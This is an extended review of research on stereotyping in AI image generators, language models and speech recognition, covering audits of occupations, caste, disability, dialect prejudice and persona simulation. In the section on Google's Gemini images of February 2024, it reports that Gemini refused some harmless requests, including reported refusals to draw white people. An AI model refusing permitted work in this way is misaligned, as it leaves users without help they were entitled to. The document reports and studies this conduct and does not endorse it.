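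These percentages are rough. The team used CLIP, the labelling model that OpenAI had found to be biased, to assign each face to the race it most resembled out of three (white, Black or Asian), and Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP.

The failure of prompts written to counter stereotypes doesn't depend on that measurement. Most images for "a white poor person" still showed people with darker skin, sometimes with blue eyes added. "An African man and his mansion" produced a simple hut or a broken structure, and adding "wealthy" put the man in a suit but left the house unchanged. Google's image search found an African man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed on the web. DALL·E, which had safeguards against bias, was prompted for a disabled woman leading a meeting but showed her listening. When "blonde" replaced "disabled" in the prompt, the image showed the woman leading.

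Luccioni and colleagues used DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate portraits of people in 146 occupations. To avoid assigning a gender or ethnicity to invented people, they also generated 2,040 reference images from prompts that combined the two in many ways, such as "Black woman". Software sorted these reference images into 24 groups of similar-looking pictures, and the team checked which group each occupational portrait most resembled. The table compares the share of portraits in groups associated with "woman" with women's share of the American workforce. Each row covers a fifth of the occupations.

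| Occupations, by women's share | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The bottom two rows show fewer women than the workforce does. Exaggerating existing majorities would have produced more, so the generators must also have leaned towards men in general. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) found the same lean in Stable Diffusion's pictures of an unspecified "person". It also found sexualised images of women, mostly Latin American women.

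The two audits had different results for DALL·E. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders in its occupational images, whereas Luccioni and colleagues found it the least diverse of the three systems. OpenAI had announced a technique for increasing diversity in July 2022 without fully explaining it. The company may not have applied the technique everywhere, but neither team could check this.

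### Surnames, race and caste

Recent audits also use less obvious cues than job titles. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 prompts, each naming a surname, an American place or an occupation, and generated 100 images per prompt. For each surname, they compared the apparent race of the people in the images with census figures for Americans with that name.

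Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people more than the other two models did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Stable Diffusion 3.5 was furthest from the census overall but had the widest range of skin tones. A school that wanted variety would therefore rank the models differently from one that wanted to match the census. Mucher and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to the institution. They tested fast, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the same companies' best models.

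Surnames matter even more for caste. In an earlier audit, Ghosh put explicit caste labels into prompts for Stable Diffusion and found that the model showed lower-caste people only in certain occupations. Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, used names alone, without mentioning caste. In December 2025 they generated 1,536 images with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, using 16 Indian names. Some were traditionally upper-caste, some lower-caste, some common to both, and some had no surname. The prompts placed one or two of these people in scenes such as eating, studying, working or praying.

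When the prompt put people in their own neighbourhood, a woman with an upper-caste name stood smiling on a clean street with flowers. A person with a lower-caste name appeared as a cleaner in worn clothes, holding a broom on a dirty street. One background had a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", after a lower-caste community. In two scenes of joint prayer, people with an upper-caste name or no surname led while people with lower-caste names sat to the side. Hindu deities also appeared in homes, schools and workplaces, although the prompt had not asked for them.

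The banner is hard to dismiss because nothing in the prompt called for it. Singh and colleagues' other interpretations are more open to dispute. For example, they see ritual purity in a picture of an upper-caste woman eating alone at home, but a generator might show anyone eating alone. They ran each prompt once for each person or pair, discussed the images among themselves and published no rates. They also withheld the names because exposure could harm real people who have them. That is a good reason, but it prevents anyone else from repeating the exact test. Having coders who don't know the names count the brooms in a hundred images per name would show how regular the pattern is.

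### Disability

In *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026) ran 352 prompts through 17 models, 20 times each, producing 119,680 images. They compared prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book" with versions that did not mention disability. In every model, "disabled" and "mobility impaired" mostly produced images with wheelchairs. Blind people were often shown wearing blindfolds.

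Older white women appeared about 11 times as often in images of "disabled" people as in images from prompts that didn't mention a disability, and young white women about a third as often. The images tended to show male wheelchair users out in public and female wheelchair users at home.

A wheelchair is a reasonable response to the prompt, because many disabilities can't be seen and a picture with no sign of one would seem to ignore the request. The stereotype lies in how rarely the images show anything else, and in the ages and settings, which the prompt did not require. The audit leaves out cognitive and intellectual disabilities because they are hard to see, although cognitive impairments are the most common type of disability among American adults.

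The same study suggests that automated scoring may help the pattern last. When CLIP scored how well each image matched a disability prompt, the groups of images dominated by wheelchairs and blindfolds scored highest. Developers who use such scores to select training pictures or compare models may therefore be favouring stereotyped images. No disabled people judged the images in this audit. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that an earlier survey, which did ask disabled people, found many portrayals of sad or lonely wheelchair users.

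### Africa and images of poverty

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev and colleagues asked the image generator Midjourney for pictures of Black African doctors treating white children. Only one image in the experiment showed a Black figure tending a white child, according to Michigan Public (2023). It came from a request for traditional healers, and the child was shirtless and wore several bead necklaces.

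In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how generators portray countries. They used four models to make 160,000 images of ten ordinary things, such as houses and cars, in 16 countries. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the wealth visible in each image from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury). Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in 77% of the images of cars in Nigeria, and paved roads appeared in 85% of those in the United States.

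Nigeria is poorer than Japan, so a gap between the averages does not prove distortion. The variety within each country is better evidence. Basu and colleagues measured it with

diversity = (e^H − 1) ÷ (n − 1),

where n is the number of possible ratings and H is their entropy, a measure of how evenly the images spread across them. If every image gets the same rating, the score is 0, and an even spread across all five ratings gives 1. The average country scored 0.36 for wealth, about what an even spread across two and a half of the five levels would give.

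Real photographs from GeoDE, a collection with contributors in many countries, scored only slightly higher for variety in wealth than the generators' images. The generators' clearest failure was in showing both shabby and well-kept versions of a thing, where they averaged 0.34 for variety, against 0.61 for GeoDE. Gemini's wealth ratings agreed fairly well with those of people from the countries shown, but the team could not recruit raters for Nigeria, so the Nigerian scores depend on the software alone.

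Newer models did not do better. FLUX.1 gave almost everything a polished look, which narrowed the gap between countries, but its images were also the most alike. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) likewise found that older OpenAI models could produce more varied pictures of Vienna than newer ones. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Ugandan evaluators noticed that even images of Kampala, their capital, showed only rural scenes and poorer people.

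Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, used OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Nano Banana Pro to generate images of people from 206 countries cooking, jogging, playing football, drinking coffee and working on a laptop. In 28.4% of the images, including some of people jogging, someone wore traditional dress. Such images were disproportionately common for the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. Each model generated only one image per country and activity, so the regional pattern is much more reliable than the result for any single country.

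PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that a search for "poverty" on the stock-picture site Freepik returned only AI images. Alenichev calls the trend "poverty porn 2.0". Freepik's chief executive said customers create the demand and the platform is not responsible for it.

Researchers have tested video generators far less than image generators. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025), a case study of OpenAI's Sora, described the field as unexplored. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) adapted a test from psychology to measure whether Sora's videos associate race and gender with pleasant or unpleasant things. The test can reveal a bias too diffuse to spot in any one clip, but it does not measure what a viewer is likely to see.

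### The Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 and got some with dark skin. Others posted Gemini's images of Black Vikings and a female pope. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, as *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) recounts, and restored it with a new model that August.

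Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish the instructions. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stable Bias* who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team, described a likely method, in which software adds ethnic terms to a prompt without showing the user.

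Image generation systems commonly rewrite users' prompts. Liu and colleagues explain that when a user asks GPT-4o for a picture, the language model expands the request before passing it to an image model. It expanded "Generate an image of Vienna" into a paragraph that included the cathedral and the opera house, and the resulting picture showed both from a viewpoint where they can't be seen together.

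A blanket instruction to vary people's race fails because prompts omit race for different reasons. "A doctor" could be of any race, but the historical setting largely determines the race of "a German soldier in 1943". Users can't see the instruction, so they can't correct it, and they may mistake the result for what the model learned about history.

Some critics saw Gemini's behaviour as an overcorrection, and Elon Musk called it racist. Users complained that Gemini refused to draw white people at all. Raghavan accepted part of this criticism, writing that someone who asks for a white veterinarian should get one. Mitchell argued in Time that Google had thought too little about ethics, not too much, and should have worked out beforehand which uses call for variety and which for accuracy. Africa Is a Country's *When a black viking meets a black slave trader* (2024), by the researchers behind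 the Midjourney test, discusses AI's distortions of history alongside older tropes that generators were already reproducing, such as white saviours and suffering Black and Brown people.

The early audits support Mitchell's side insofar as the uncorrected defaults were skewed. But the crude fix did not help the people it added, since an image of a dark-skinned man in a Nazi-era uniform shows him as a servant of a regime that persecuted Black people.

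Hidden prompt rewriting can also introduce a stereotype. DALL·E 3 added the word "traditional" to the prompts behind 50.3% of the images that Alsudais labelled as showing traditional dress, and behind 16.6% of the others. The word can't be the whole cause, since about half of the images with traditional dress came from prompts without it. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) tested open requests for diversity in pictures of occupations. Some models' pictures became more varied, some became uniform in a new way, and some barely changed.

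In *Draw an Ugly Person*, Kwon (2025) found that four AI models mostly drew "ugly" people as old white men, and attributed this partly to efforts to protect minorities from negative portrayals. This explanation is plausible, but the 624 images can't show why the models drew people that way. Pictures of old white villains in the training data might have had the same effect.

### Invented people and artificial prompts

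The people in generated images are not real, so most audits have to guess their race from appearance. Mucher and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other for each image. Latino Americans can be of any race, so each light-skinned Latina whom the software labels White increases the measured excess of white people. The software may also have the same stereotypes as the generators. If it is more likely to label the same person Black in a poor street than in an office, the audit will overstate the link between race and poverty in the images.

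To make classification more reliable, Mucher and colleagues asked for ID-style portraits with neutral expressions and clean backgrounds. This removes misleading clues, but it also removes the streets, clothes and tools in which Singh and colleagues found signs of caste. Few people ask a generator for ID photographs of strangers, or type "a photo of the face of a poor person". Real requests are often longer and specify more details. The companies have records of what people type, but the auditors had to invent their prompts, so their percentages describe a model's tendencies rather than what its users usually see.

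The cleaner with the broom isn't a real person, so unlike Jacky Alciné, who could recognise himself under the word "gorilla", the cleaner can't be insulted or ask for a correction. Any harm has to reach real people, including people who share the cleaner's name, through those who see the picture. Aid agencies are drawn to generated images partly because they show no real person. Alenichev notes that the images are cheap and that nobody has to ask for consent. The people whose poverty such a picture represents have no say in it either.

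## Tests of language models

Researchers test language models for stereotyping in two ways. Some ask a model to choose between answers and check whether it picks the stereotyped one. Others let it write freely and look for patterns across many texts. A model can score almost perfectly on the first kind of test and still rely on stereotypes in the stories it writes.

### Choosing an answer and writing a story

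BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a well-known test of the first kind. One item describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable using it. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype about old people. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model scored 99.7% on BBQ. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such scores with the stories that Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 other models write.

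Other benchmarks use pairs of sentences that differ in the group they mention, and record which sentence the model rates as more probable. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four collections of such pairs. They found that the designers had often not defined what they were measuring, and that many items did not test a stereotype. An invented example is the pair "Norway exports a lot of salmon" and "Bolivia exports a lot of salmon". A model that rates the first as more probable has learned something about trade, and neither sentence is about Norwegians or Bolivians as people. A benchmark that counted this result as bias would give the more accurate model the worse score. Other flawed items change more than the group, so the model may rate one sentence as more probable because of its grammar.

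BBQ avoids this problem because each of its questions has a correct answer. But it rewards a model for declining to guess, whereas a model writing a story has to supply at least some details about the main character, such as an age, a job or a home. A model can therefore score well on BBQ and still write stereotyped fiction. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) cites research that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in realistic tasks, including writing bedtime stories.

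### How StereoTales finds an association

Le Jeune and colleagues started with 19 personal attributes, such as age, religion, income and immigration status, which have 79 possible values in total. They combined each value with 36 situations, including going to a job interview, playing golf and robbing a grocery store, to make 2,844 story prompts. Each prompt fixes one attribute, for example that the main character is Muslim, and leaves the other 18 to the model. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. The team ran every prompt once on each of the 23 models, which produced about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words.

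Three smaller language models labelled the main character's attributes in each story. The researchers kept the majority label, or "unknown" if all three labels differed or the story gave no clear evidence. When the researchers checked 30 stories by hand, the automated labels differed from theirs on 4.8% of the attributes. They checked only English and French stories, so the error rate in Hindi or Arabic could be higher.

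The next step was to find traits that appeared unusually often alongside the trait in the prompt. The team measured this with lift:

lift = P(b given a) ÷ P(b),

where a is the trait in the prompt and b is a trait that the model added. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories and makes 80 of the main characters cleaners, or 8%. In 50 of the stories the prompt had said that the character was an immigrant, and 12 of those 50 are cleaners, or 24%. The lift is 24% ÷ 8% = 3, so immigrants in these stories are three times as likely to be cleaners as characters in general. The team kept associations with a lift of at least 2 that also passed tests for statistical significance.

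A high lift does not mean that most members of the group have the trait. In the invented example, three-quarters of the immigrants are not cleaners. Lift also has a ceiling, because P(b given a) can't exceed 100%. If a model made 60% of all its characters women, the lift for "woman" could never exceed 1.67, and the method would miss the pattern even if every nurse were a woman.

Many of the associations that pass these tests are harmless, such as the one between being over 65 and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, the team recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, who each rated 50 associations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. Each association received about eight ratings, and the team called it harmful if the median was 4 ("agree") or higher.

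### What the stories had in common

Every model tested produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each also produced around 200 associations that the raters did not consider harmful. Harmful associations made up 15% of the total.

All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts. Nine disproportionately put Jewish characters in business, finance or law, and 12 made characters in those fields disproportionately Jewish. Three gave women administrative jobs unusually often. About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues infer that these associations came from similar training data and methods, which is plausible, since ten companies built the models.

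Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that users rated more highly in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots' answers, tended to produce a slightly higher number of harmful associations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 38, the most of the three Anthropic models, despite its BBQ score.

The associations counted as harmful differ widely. All 23 models linked low income with little education, and poor health with disability. Most people would recognise these as real patterns, and raters judged 26 of the 50 associations they found most harmful to be common in real-world data. A common association can still stereotype people, as when image taggers correctly tag men by profession and women by looks. But a count that gives "poor health and disability" the same weight as "Jewish and finance" is a weak basis for ranking models.

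The team also asked the 23 models to rate the same associations. The models' ratings broadly agreed with people's, with a correlation of 0.62, but they rated associations involving age, religion, education, income and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and those involving gender as more harmful. Education and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, so a developer that relied on a model to check its own fiction would be more likely to miss some of the most common problems.

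### Changing the language or the instructions

About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models often portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. The models linked living in the countryside with being illiterate almost only in languages that they associated with developing countries.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested whether prompts in each language produce stereotypes about minorities in the places where it is spoken. They listed minority groups for each language before running the tests, then compared how many harmful associations about each group appeared in that language and in others. Dutch prompts produced more harmful associations about people from the Middle East, French prompts more about Jewish people and sub-Saharan Africans, and English prompts more about Latin Americans and South Asians.

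The paper concludes that models adopt the biases most prominent in the language of the prompt, but its full results are more mixed. Of the 26 tests on minority groups with enough data, seven found a significant increase, four found a significant decrease and 15 found no clear change. None of the eight tests on Muslims found an increase, and Spanish prompts produced a decrease. There is good evidence that the targets change with the language, but weaker evidence that they change in the predicted direction.

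Three of the four decreases concerned Christians in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, where the team had listed them as a minority. The models produced more harmful associations about Christians in languages where Christianity is the majority religion. In English stories with a Christian main character, 78% of the characters had a low income and 46% came from Latin America. The models seem to have associated "Christian" with poor immigrants, which may explain the difference. An apparent stereotype about religion may therefore concern class and origin instead.

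Finally, the team tested whether a sentence added to the prompt would help. They ran 3,555 prompts on all 23 models with each of three versions and counted the distinct associations that resulted:

| Added instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Focus on fairness and objectivity | 379 | 94 |
| Be unbiased and do not rely on stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

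Asking for fairness made no measurable difference. Forbidding stereotypes reduced the total by 17%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Harmful associations fell by a similar proportion, but this fall was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The ban probably helps a little, but most of the harmful associations remained.

### How far to trust the StereoTales counts

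All the raters lived in the UK, and 90% of them were white. They may not recognise an insult that depends on Indian caste or on regional prejudice in Italy. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because raters from different cultures would have disagreed more, and they therefore describe their counts as lower bounds. Stereotypes that the raters missed would make the counts too low, but the counts could also be too high, because people elsewhere might not consider some of the associations that these raters called harmful to be so.

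The raters saw only pairs of traits, not the stories. An affectionate story about a Jewish accountant counts as much towards the association between "Jewish" and "finance" as a dull or vicious one. The study therefore provides evidence of stereotyping across many outputs, which a reader of a single story may not notice, but very little evidence about whether individual stories use demeaning language.

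These prompts, like those in the image audits, were artificial. They required many details about the character's background and suggested topics such as religion, immigration status and housing. A model that has to include so many details in 200 words may rely on stereotypes.

Six of the seven authors work for Giskard, which sells testing of AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in showing that standard tests miss problems. They published their code, the stories and the ratings, which lets others check the counts or have people in other countries rate the associations again.

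### Stories for children

*Once Upon a Bias*, from November 2026, tests a request closer to ordinary use, a parent asking for a bedtime story. It examines how the story changes when the request says "son" instead of "daughter" while the model, the narrator's role and the cultural setting stay the same. It compares the words used for roles, fields of activity and personal traits. It also examines whether the effect of the child's gender depends on who is narrating and which country the prompt mentions.

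Unlike in StereoTales, the word that changes in this design describes the child who will hear the story, not the main character. A model could tell a son and a daughter the same story about a lost dragon, so a consistent difference in what the characters do would be harder to explain as realism. Such a difference would sometimes be welcome, since some parents want a heroine for their daughter, but they might not want the heroine's ambitions to differ from a hero's.

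Stories about animals leave the model even freer, because a fox or a bear needs no gender. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) studies gender in AI-generated animal stories and reviews earlier work on how models handle it. Lucy and Bamman found that GPT-3 mainly described feminine characters by their appearance and associated masculine characters with power. Gillespie later found that leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving the subject of an ambiguous story a gender, and suspected that the companies had intervened. Avoiding gender prevents some stereotypes, but it also complicates the tests. Counting "he" and "she" reveals nothing about a story without pronouns, even if its characters still fill stereotyped roles, such as the brave one and the pretty one.

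### Judging people by their dialect

The tests described so far name the group in the prompt, but a model can also respond to how someone writes. Sociolinguists study people's reactions to dialect with the matched guise technique, in which listeners rate the character of speakers of two dialects. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the technique for 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

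Researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, and translated each into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". They placed each version in a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. A second set of tweets, in which the texts in the two dialects did not match in meaning, gave broadly similar results.

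GPT-4's top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant" when the prompt named African Americans, but "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" when it contained only text in African American English. Across the models, the adjectives for the dialect were closest to the stereotypes of Black people that Americans reported in a 1933 study, and were even more negative overall.

The models also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial in which a tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the texts in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When the choice was between life imprisonment and death for an imaginary murderer, they chose death for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standard English ones. These figures show an association between dialect and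 harsher judgments, but they cannot predict real verdicts because no court decides cases from an unrelated tweet.

Training on human feedback made the adjectives that models chose for African Americans much more favourable when the prompt named the group, but had no significant effect on those chosen for speakers of the dialect. Larger models processed the dialect better but had a stronger bias against it. Developers had corrected only the problem they were looking for, as Google had when it blocked the word "gorilla".

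### Dialect tests on newer models

Those models are now old, but three studies from 2026 have tested newer ones. The broadest is *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026). Between January and March 2026, Törnberg gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, short texts and asked yes-or-no questions about the writer. In one experiment he changed only a first name, and in the other he compared standard English with African American English. The table shows the average change in the share of "yes" answers across all the models, in percentage points.

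| Question | Black name compared with white name | African American English compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Is this an educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Is the person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is the person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than those with white names, though none of these gaps was significant on its own. Arab names had a larger advantage of 7.6 points. When the cue was dialect, the gap reversed in every model. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for bias against names because auditors often test for it, but did little about bias against dialect. His results fit this explanation but can't confirm it, since he did not compare the models before and after such training. They do show that an employer who checked a hiring tool only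 by swapping names could miss a much larger bias.

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was far more extreme than the average. It classified the tone as professional for 94% of the standard texts and none of the dialect texts. It linked 22% of the dialect texts with prison, but none of the standard texts.

Some of the table's largest gaps have another possible explanation. Many readers would call "ain't" informal, so the question about professional tone may partly measure formality. This objection is weaker for the results on prison and intelligence, because informal language is not evidence about either. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general dislike of dialects or of non-standard English could explain their results, and found that neither was enough. Törnberg also used only 15 introductions and 20 messages in dialect. He produced them by applying a list of grammatical features to standard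 texts, so they may contain more of those features than most people's writing does.

The way he presented the texts may also have widened the gaps, because each prompt contained ten texts, usually in a mixture of both dialects. For *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, first separately and then in pairs with the same meaning. When the models rated tweets separately, they already favoured standard English on nearly every trait, mostly by small or moderate amounts. Rating them in pairs generally widened the differences. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%, although some other versions of Meta's Llama did not show the same increase.

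Hiring software often ranks applicants against one another, so a test that submits one application at a time could underestimate the bias. Kondapally and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. The gaps shrank on some traits and grew on others.

The third study extends the method beyond the United States. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten openly available models on 260 sentences in four varieties of English, including Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They measured the probability each model assigned to adjectives describing the writer as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of negative adjectives. For African American English, one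 of the largest increases was for "shady". For Pidgin, the largest were for "corrupt" and "lazy" in a tenant and "foreign" in a neighbour.

Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, had the opposite effect on negative adjectives, so the models do not respond in the same way to every sign that a writer is Nigerian. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and two native speakers checked them, so they may not represent how Nigerians usually write.

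The effects were also small. Abdullah and Orji found dialect differences only modestly larger than those in their baseline, which compared people who like red with people who like blue. Pidgin raised the probability of both positive and negative adjectives, including both "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate. A consistent stereotype would raise one and lower the other, so part of the Pidgin result may reflect text that the models process poorly. The evidence for African American English is stronger, because negative adjectives became more probable and positive ones less probable in all three housing situations.

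Together, the retests leave little doubt that the bias against African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found also appears in later models. Its size ranges from barely above the baseline to 77 points, depending on the question and the rest of the prompt.

### Models that stand in for people

Some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey participants. They tell a model to answer as a Black woman, for example, or as someone with impaired vision. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested whether such answers resemble those of people in those groups.

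The study covered 16 identities and 3,200 human participants. Some participants answered as themselves, while others imitated a group they did not belong to, as when a white person answers as a Black person. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions, and the researchers measured whether each model's text was closer to the group's own answers or to outsiders' imitations. They used six similarity measures because there is no single correct way to compare free text.

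One question was what life is like for a member of the group in American society. Across 24 comparisons for each identity (four models on six measures), the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On opinion questions, such as those about immigration, this pattern persisted for the first two groups but was less common for white people. It did not appear when the task was to label text, for example as toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers.

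For example, when answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person has no obvious reason to mention sight when asked about immigration, though a sighted person imagining blindness might well begin with what they could no longer see.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. Web pages rarely show who wrote them, so a model has little chance to learn which opinions come from blind authors. A page that contains the words "blind person" may well have been written by someone who is not blind. The result for white people fits this explanation, since white Americans rarely mention their own race and other people may be more likely to mention it.

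Flattening is a separate problem, in which a model gives too narrow a range of answers for a group. Suppose 60 of 100 women support a policy and 40 oppose it. A model that supports the policy 95 times out of 100 when answering for women reflects the majority view but rarely gives the minority one. If most of the women who oppose the policy are Black, the model's answers also obscure a difference between Black and white women. The researchers measured flattening by how many distinct answers each source gave and how far apart those answers were, and report that it occurred in the models they tested.

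They attribute flattening to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This is only partly supported mathematically, because a model scores best in that training when its probabilities match the real proportions. Later tuning or settings that favour typical output must also contribute, as with image generators.

Two changes helped but solved neither problem. Prompting the model with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black men, probably because text appears with its author's name more often than with a racial label. Making the model choose less likely words more often increased the variety of its answers. The experiments date from July and August 2023, so the exact counts may not hold for current models, but these also learn from text that seldom identifies its authors.

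The consequences of a language model imitating a group poorly depend on how its answers are used. In a trial run of a questionnaire, they may only waste time. If they replace answers from the people concerned, outsiders' beliefs can displace those people's own, as has happened to disabled people before. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people preferred inclusion and less stigma.

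## Interviews and surveys with the people categorised

A language model that answers as a blind woman may give only a sighted person's idea of blindness. A few studies have asked members of marginalised groups themselves how they react when software mishears, mislabels or misportrays them. The negative feelings these participants report are called experiential harm.

### People whom voice assistants mishear

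Speech recognition software turns speech into text for assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Developers have trained it mostly on speakers of standard American English, so it transcribes some groups' speech more accurately than others', although it does not assign users to groups. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, cite research on five large companies' systems that found error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers.

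Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, asked speakers of under-represented American dialects what it is like to live with such errors. They recruited 494 people at four sites between July 2023 and August 2025, and analysed answers from the 215 who had the right background and had nearly completed the questionnaire. Respondents could tick more than one difficulty and more than one way of coping.

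| Site and main groups | People | Main recruitment route | Felt excluded by culture, ethnicity or race | Felt self-conscious about their speech | Stop using the technology when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (African American) | 86 | Community centres, a conference of Black engineers | 44% | 17% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast (African American, French Creole) | 61 | Word of mouth | 52% | 36% | 36% |
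| Miami Beach (Hispanic and Black Caribbean) | 43 | Students and staff of one university | 63% | 26% | 56% |
| Tucson (Native American) | 25 | A Yaqui cultural centre, a university centre for Native students | 72% | 44% | 80% |

Tucson had the highest figure in every column, but only 25 people answered there. The sites also differed in more than dialect. Engineers at a conference, for example, may be less bothered than students when a device fails. Liang and Wassink interpret the last column as people abandoning voice technology completely. However, everyone in the study had reported using it regularly, so many of them may have meant that they give up on the task at hand.

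Most people kept trying, and about 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites that offered more detailed options, more than 70% spoke louder and a similar share spoke more slowly. A Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" when they needed Siri to respond at once. A participant in Tucson reported thinking far more about their own speech than in daily life. Liang and Wassink call this invisible labour. A company could record a command as successful even though the user had to change their accent to be understood.

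Some of the labour is emotional. One participant in Miami Beach deals with the frustration by telling themselves to relax because the system is still learning. A participant in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." A Navajo speaker in Tucson reported automatically feeling inferior because the technology was not made for Native people. When it fails, the speaker first wonders what they are doing wrong, although they know the fault isn't theirs.

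Liang and Wassink consider it one of their most important findings that people blame themselves even when they know the system is at fault. The quotations show that this happens but not how often, because the study doesn't count the people who blamed themselves, and the two fullest descriptions come from that one Navajo speaker. The closest figure is the 27% across all sites who felt self-conscious about their speech.

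Mengesha and colleagues had earlier run a diary study, which relies less on memory. For two weeks, 30 African Americans recorded when they used voice technology and described what had gone wrong. When it failed, 23 felt frustrated, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and 10 anxious. All but two changed how they spoke to it. A young woman from Baltimore objected that she had to change "how I speak and who I am, just to talk to technology".

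The diaries contain less self-blame. Most participants blamed the technology, and five blamed the way they had spoken. Only six of the 30 said that race came to mind when an error occurred. These counts don't support the claim in Mengesha and colleagues' discussion that African Americans attribute errors to their race rather than to the system. Six in 30 may even be too high a share for African Americans in general, because the researchers chose participants from 1,865 people who answered a screening survey and accepted only those who already believed that errors happened because of how they speak.

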